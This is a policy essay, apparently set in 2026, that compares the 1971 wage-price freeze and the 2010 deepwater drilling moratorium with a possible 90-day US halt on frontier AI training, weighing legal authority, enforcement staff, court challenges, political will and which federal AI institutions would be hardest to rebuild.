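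Most people obeyed the freeze. The Economic Report of the President's *Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act* (1972) reports that the IRS made more than 85,000 spot checks and found over 90% in compliance. The public sent in nearly 50,000 complaints, more than 60% of which involved no violation. Only eight cases had reached court when the freeze ended. Officials considered nearly 6,000 requests for exceptions and granted five individual exemptions.

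The administration was judging its own work, but its price data support the claim. Excluding raw farm products, 86% of 120,000 consumer items cost the same in November as in October. Even dividends, which the law did not cover, mostly stayed the same. The Commerce Secretary sent telegrams to about 1,300 large corporations asking them not to raise dividends, and nearly all agreed.

A meat cutters' union challenged President Nixon's wage and price freeze in court on 10 September 1971, arguing that Congress could not give the President such broad power. On 22 October, with three weeks of the freeze left, three judges unanimously upheld the law that authorized it. No such law authorizes a President to halt AI training today.

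The freeze suggests that a halt could be put into effect quickly. A small, unprepared office carried out a national order within days because it had a clear statute and could use other agencies' offices. Violations of a halt would be harder to detect, though. A tenant notices a higher rent and knows whom to complain about, but customers can't see a training run, so a halt would depend on employees to report violations or on inspectors who understood job logs. Those inspectors would need more training than an IRS employee, who could learn to check a price list in a morning. But a halt might directly affect only 15 businesses, whereas the freeze covered some 11.6 million.

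The freeze also worked better than what followed. From November 1971, a Pay Board and a Price Commission ran more flexible controls, which lasted until April 1974 and failed to contain inflation. The administration had expected that keeping the original freeze indefinitely would cause trouble, because prices have to move as products and demand change. An AI halt would face a similar problem as algorithms improved and developers learned to do more below the limit.

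### The drilling moratorium of 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010). It had about as many inspectors in 1985, but the number of deepwater wells in production had since grown from 65 to 602. Two years before the explosion, investigators had found officials in one MMS programme accepting gifts from oil companies and using drugs with the companies' employees.

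MMS nevertheless stopped the drilling. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on new deepwater wells, and two days later the agency told the companies to stop drilling. Work halted on 33 rigs, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, which reproduces an account by the national commission on the spill.

Interior already had the power to suspend offshore drilling that threatened serious harm. Companies needed its permits to drill, and the rigs' locations were known. Sixty inspectors were too few to supervise 4,000 facilities properly, but they could easily tell whether 33 very large rigs were operating. AI developers need no permit to train a model, which is probably the biggest difference between the two cases.

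The courts also moved quickly. Companies that serve the rigs sued on 7 June, and Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after Salazar's order. His ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), criticises the evidence behind the ban. Salazar's one-page memorandum barely explained the ban.

The Interior Department's safety report said that seven experts from the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed its recommendations. Five of them and three other experts said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket moratorium, and complained that officials had added it after the experts' final review.

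Interior asked an appeals court to keep the ban in force while it appealed. The court refused on 8 July because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Salazar had announced right after the ruling against the ban that he would issue a new moratorium, which probably discouraged companies from sending crews back to the rigs.

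Salazar issued the new ban on 12 July. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) describes new evidence that companies could not contain a blowout while the BP spill was using up the available response equipment. The new ban was based on a rig's drilling equipment instead of water depth. In September, Feldman, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, observed that it covered exactly the same rigs. He later held Interior in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) explains that his injunction had rested on flaws in how Interior issued the first ban, so it did not forbid a second one with better reasons.

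Salazar lifted the drilling moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. Under the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010), a company that wanted to drill had to show that it could get equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it was following the new safety rules. The 90-day AI order has no such conditions, and no agency is ready to write them.

Permitting also slowed in shallow water, where the moratorium didn't apply. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010) reports that Interior had issued 12 shallow-water permits in the six months since the blowout, compared with about 12 a month before it. An agency that controls permits can slow an industry just by reading applications more carefully.

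For an AI halt, the worrying part is the 20 days between the ruling and the new ban. Restarting a deepwater rig takes time and is hard to conceal, whereas a developer can resume a training run from saved weights within hours. In 20 days, 100,000 H100s would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations, more than two-thirds of a forbidden run. The government would therefore need an order ready on the first day, with evidence attached and a final text that experts had agreed to. If the government's testers disagreed with the order, as they may have done over Anthropic's models in June, a developer's lawyers would use that disagreement against it, as the drilling companies did with the engineers.

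| | Price freeze, 1971 | Drilling moratorium, 2010 | 90-day AI stop, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 1970 law for this purpose | A standing power to suspend drilling | A power to allocate scarce goods |
| People available | 560 at OEP and 485 on loan, with help from 2,500 IRS employees | 60 inspectors in the Gulf | About 45 engineers, if agencies lend them |
| Who had to obey | 11.6 million businesses, workers and landlords | The operators of 33 rigs | About 15 companies |
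| Where violations show | Price tags, rent bills and payslips | At the rig | Job logs, if the logs are honest |
| First important ruling | Upheld after 68 days | Blocked after 25 days | Perhaps within a month |

### A halt in a hurry

The case for building up the surviving institutions goes roughly like this:

1. Leaders will not stop AI until it has done serious harm.
2. They will then have days or weeks to act.
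3. Staff, data and working methods take longer than that to build.
4. So whatever exists that week will decide whether the halt works.

Barnett and colleagues argue this most directly when they warn about a last-minute wake-up. They want governments to start tracking AI hardware soon, because each year of delay adds chips that someone would later have to find.

Egan and colleagues also want the government to prepare, but for a different purpose. They think waiting for AI threats to appear would be "woefully inadequate" because safeguards take time to develop. They want a working group led from the White House to write plans for particular AI emergencies, and officials, companies and researchers to rehearse them. They hope a prepared government will be less likely to panic after an accident and impose sweeping limits. An office that made a halt easier to carry out could also make one less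 likely, if it gave the President a milder option that seemed to work.

The 1971 wage and price freeze is the best evidence against the claim that everything needed for a halt would take too long to build. The Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP) had no plan, no experience with prices and only a few hundred people, but it was running a national programme within days. As in 1971, most staff for a halt could come from other agencies.

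The reply is weaker for data and methods. Nobody can borrow records of chip sales that no agency kept, or a tested way to tell training from serving that no one has developed. The argument from haste is therefore right about fairly few things. It also overestimates existing offices, as the scramble over Claude Mythos showed.

### Political will and new laws

Someone less impressed by these offices could reason as follows:

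1. A long halt needs broad support in Congress, whatever the President does first.
2. A Congress with that much support for a halt would pass a law and provide money within weeks.
3. The law and the money would supply whatever was missing.
4. So political will matters far more than the offices that survived 2025.

No prominent writer seems to defend this view in full. Maldonado comes closest because she wants Congress to define in law when the government may shut down a model. But she does not claim that the agencies are unimportant, and she would start from the testing scheme in Trump's June order, writing it into law so that later administrations could not easily reverse it.

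There is decent historical evidence for this view. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in about ten weeks, and the new agency hired tens of thousands of airport screeners within a year. By that standard, a frightened Congress could easily fund 45 inspectors or an $84 million budget for CAISSI. The government also won its main lawsuit over the freeze because Congress had acted, which shows how much a statute helps.

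The best reply comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's proposed federal law. Congress can pass the legal parts quickly, but the plan also needs ways to measure loss of control and self-improvement, and certified assessors to use them. None of these exists, and the institute expects them to take years. It notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents count.

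OpenAI's plan would also let a developer release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. The law would then bind companies only when CAISI finished its tests on time, so the size of the office would matter as much as it does now, even with new legal authority.

A halt can avoid part of this difficulty by limiting compute, which officials can do without measuring self-improvement. But they would need the missing tests to decide when training could safely resume. The lack of tests is therefore a smaller problem in the first month than in the sixth. By then, a determined Congress might have funded some of the research.

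Political will can also fade quickly. According to Financial History, the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, had called for wage and price controls for months but came out against Nixon's freeze four days after it began. In 2010 Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, a member of President Obama's own party, blocked his choice of budget director to protest the drilling moratorium, and she kept the block in place even on the day he lifted it. AI developers have far more money than Gulf Coast shipyards, and they would use the first weeks of a halt to look for a senator who would fight it as Landrieu fought the moratorium.

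Whether a halt begins and whether it lasts for years probably depend most on political will. In between, while the order is in force and Congress is still debating the statute, the halt depends on the people who already have the access, records and skills to enforce it.

### A power for the next President

Other critics doubt that keeping these institutions is a gain at all:

1. An official who can hold up a model controls its developer's income.
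2. The official can therefore demand things that have nothing to do with safety.
3. Every later administration inherits this power.
4. So institutions kept for a halt may do more harm than good before one comes.

Loesel (2026) makes most of this argument in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written in May, when the White House was considering compulsory reviews of new models. His main evidence comes from China. In 2022 the Chinese government required internet platforms to register their algorithms. The next year it extended the requirement to public AI services and added security assessments. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's answers suited the government, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel thinks an American review for cyber weapons could expand in a similar way, with reviewers asking why a model disagrees with federal policy.

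American events since then give him some support. The Pentagon had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against limits that Anthropic set for itself, and the June order led many people to suspect favouritism. Maldonado adds that companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if doing so gets their models recalled. This would affect CAISSI first, because most of its information comes from what developers volunteer.

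Supporters of a halt also have reason to worry that these institutions can help AI grow while the government favours acceleration. BIS can approve chip exports, the Energy Department can subsidise power, and CAISI can argue against other countries' rules. These effects begin now, but the halt that the institutions would help enforce may never come.

Loesel goes too far in calling the slide into political abuse inevitable. Nixon's economic controls reached far more businesses than a review of AI models would, and they eventually ended. But they also complicate the case against Loesel, because a freeze that Nixon announced for 90 days led to 32 months of controls. American courts provide some protection too, and they have struck down several of the government's orders against Anthropic.

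Loesel objects to a power to block models, but he would keep the testing centre and its voluntary evaluations. Abolishing the centre would leave the President with the same powers under export law and the Defense Production Act, but with fewer experts to tell him when he was wrong. Critics of favouritism therefore have a good case for limiting what officials may order, but a poor one for closing the offices that gather evidence.

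### What would take longest to rebuild

These arguments point to different answers for different institutions. Suppose that each one disappeared tomorrow and that Congress gave its replacement a year and as much money as it could use. From hardest to easiest, they would come out roughly like this:

| Rank | Institution or power | What would take longest | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intelligence agencies, including the NSA | Sources and collection systems abroad | Far from rebuilt |
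| 2 | National laboratories | Engineers with security clearances and experience of inspections | Far from rebuilt |
| 3 | BIS export controls | Shipping and licence records, officers abroad, habits of cooperation with allies | New rules in place, weak enforcement |
| 4 | CAISSI | Skilled evaluators and access to unreleased models | Mostly rebuilt if developers cooperate |
| 5 | Commerce's industrial surveys | Staff who understand the answers | Rebuilt within months |
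| 6 | Emergency and allocation powers | Votes in Congress | Rebuilt in days, or not at all |
| 7 | The August framework and the September accord | Agreement from a few companies | Rebuilt within weeks |

The order of the top two is debatable. The intelligence agencies come first because even a larger budget could not build a network of informants in China quickly. The laboratories could hire engineers from universities and industry, although clearances and experience would still take years. If a halt covered only the United States, losing the laboratories would matter more than losing the agencies, since the laboratories' engineers are the most likely people to check the data centres.

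BIS ranks above CAISSI mainly because of its records and its relationships with foreign officials. Congress could rewrite the chip rules quickly, but a new agency would have to reconstruct years of shipment records and persuade Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese officials to work with it. BIS's poor record on inspections lowers its ranking slightly, because a replacement would not have to be very good to match some parts of its work.

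CAISSI ranks fourth, although some people see it as the centre of federal AI safety policy. It is a small office, and IFP estimates that even a fully equipped version would cost about as much each year as one F-35A fighter jet. IFP also estimates that most test suites could run for years once built. Hiring would be harder, because IFP's budget assumes a typical salary of about $195,000 and AI developers can pay far more. CAISSI does not yet have the loss-of-control tests that a halt would need most, so those tests would not be lost if it closed.

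How easily an institution or legal power can be replaced is a poor guide to whether a President would need it on the first day. He could begin the 90-day stop without a national laboratory and would have at least a week to borrow its engineers, but he would need a legal power to cite from the start. Congress could restore the allocation power with a single vote, but if that power had lapsed by the night of the blackout, Commerce could not send an order the next morning.
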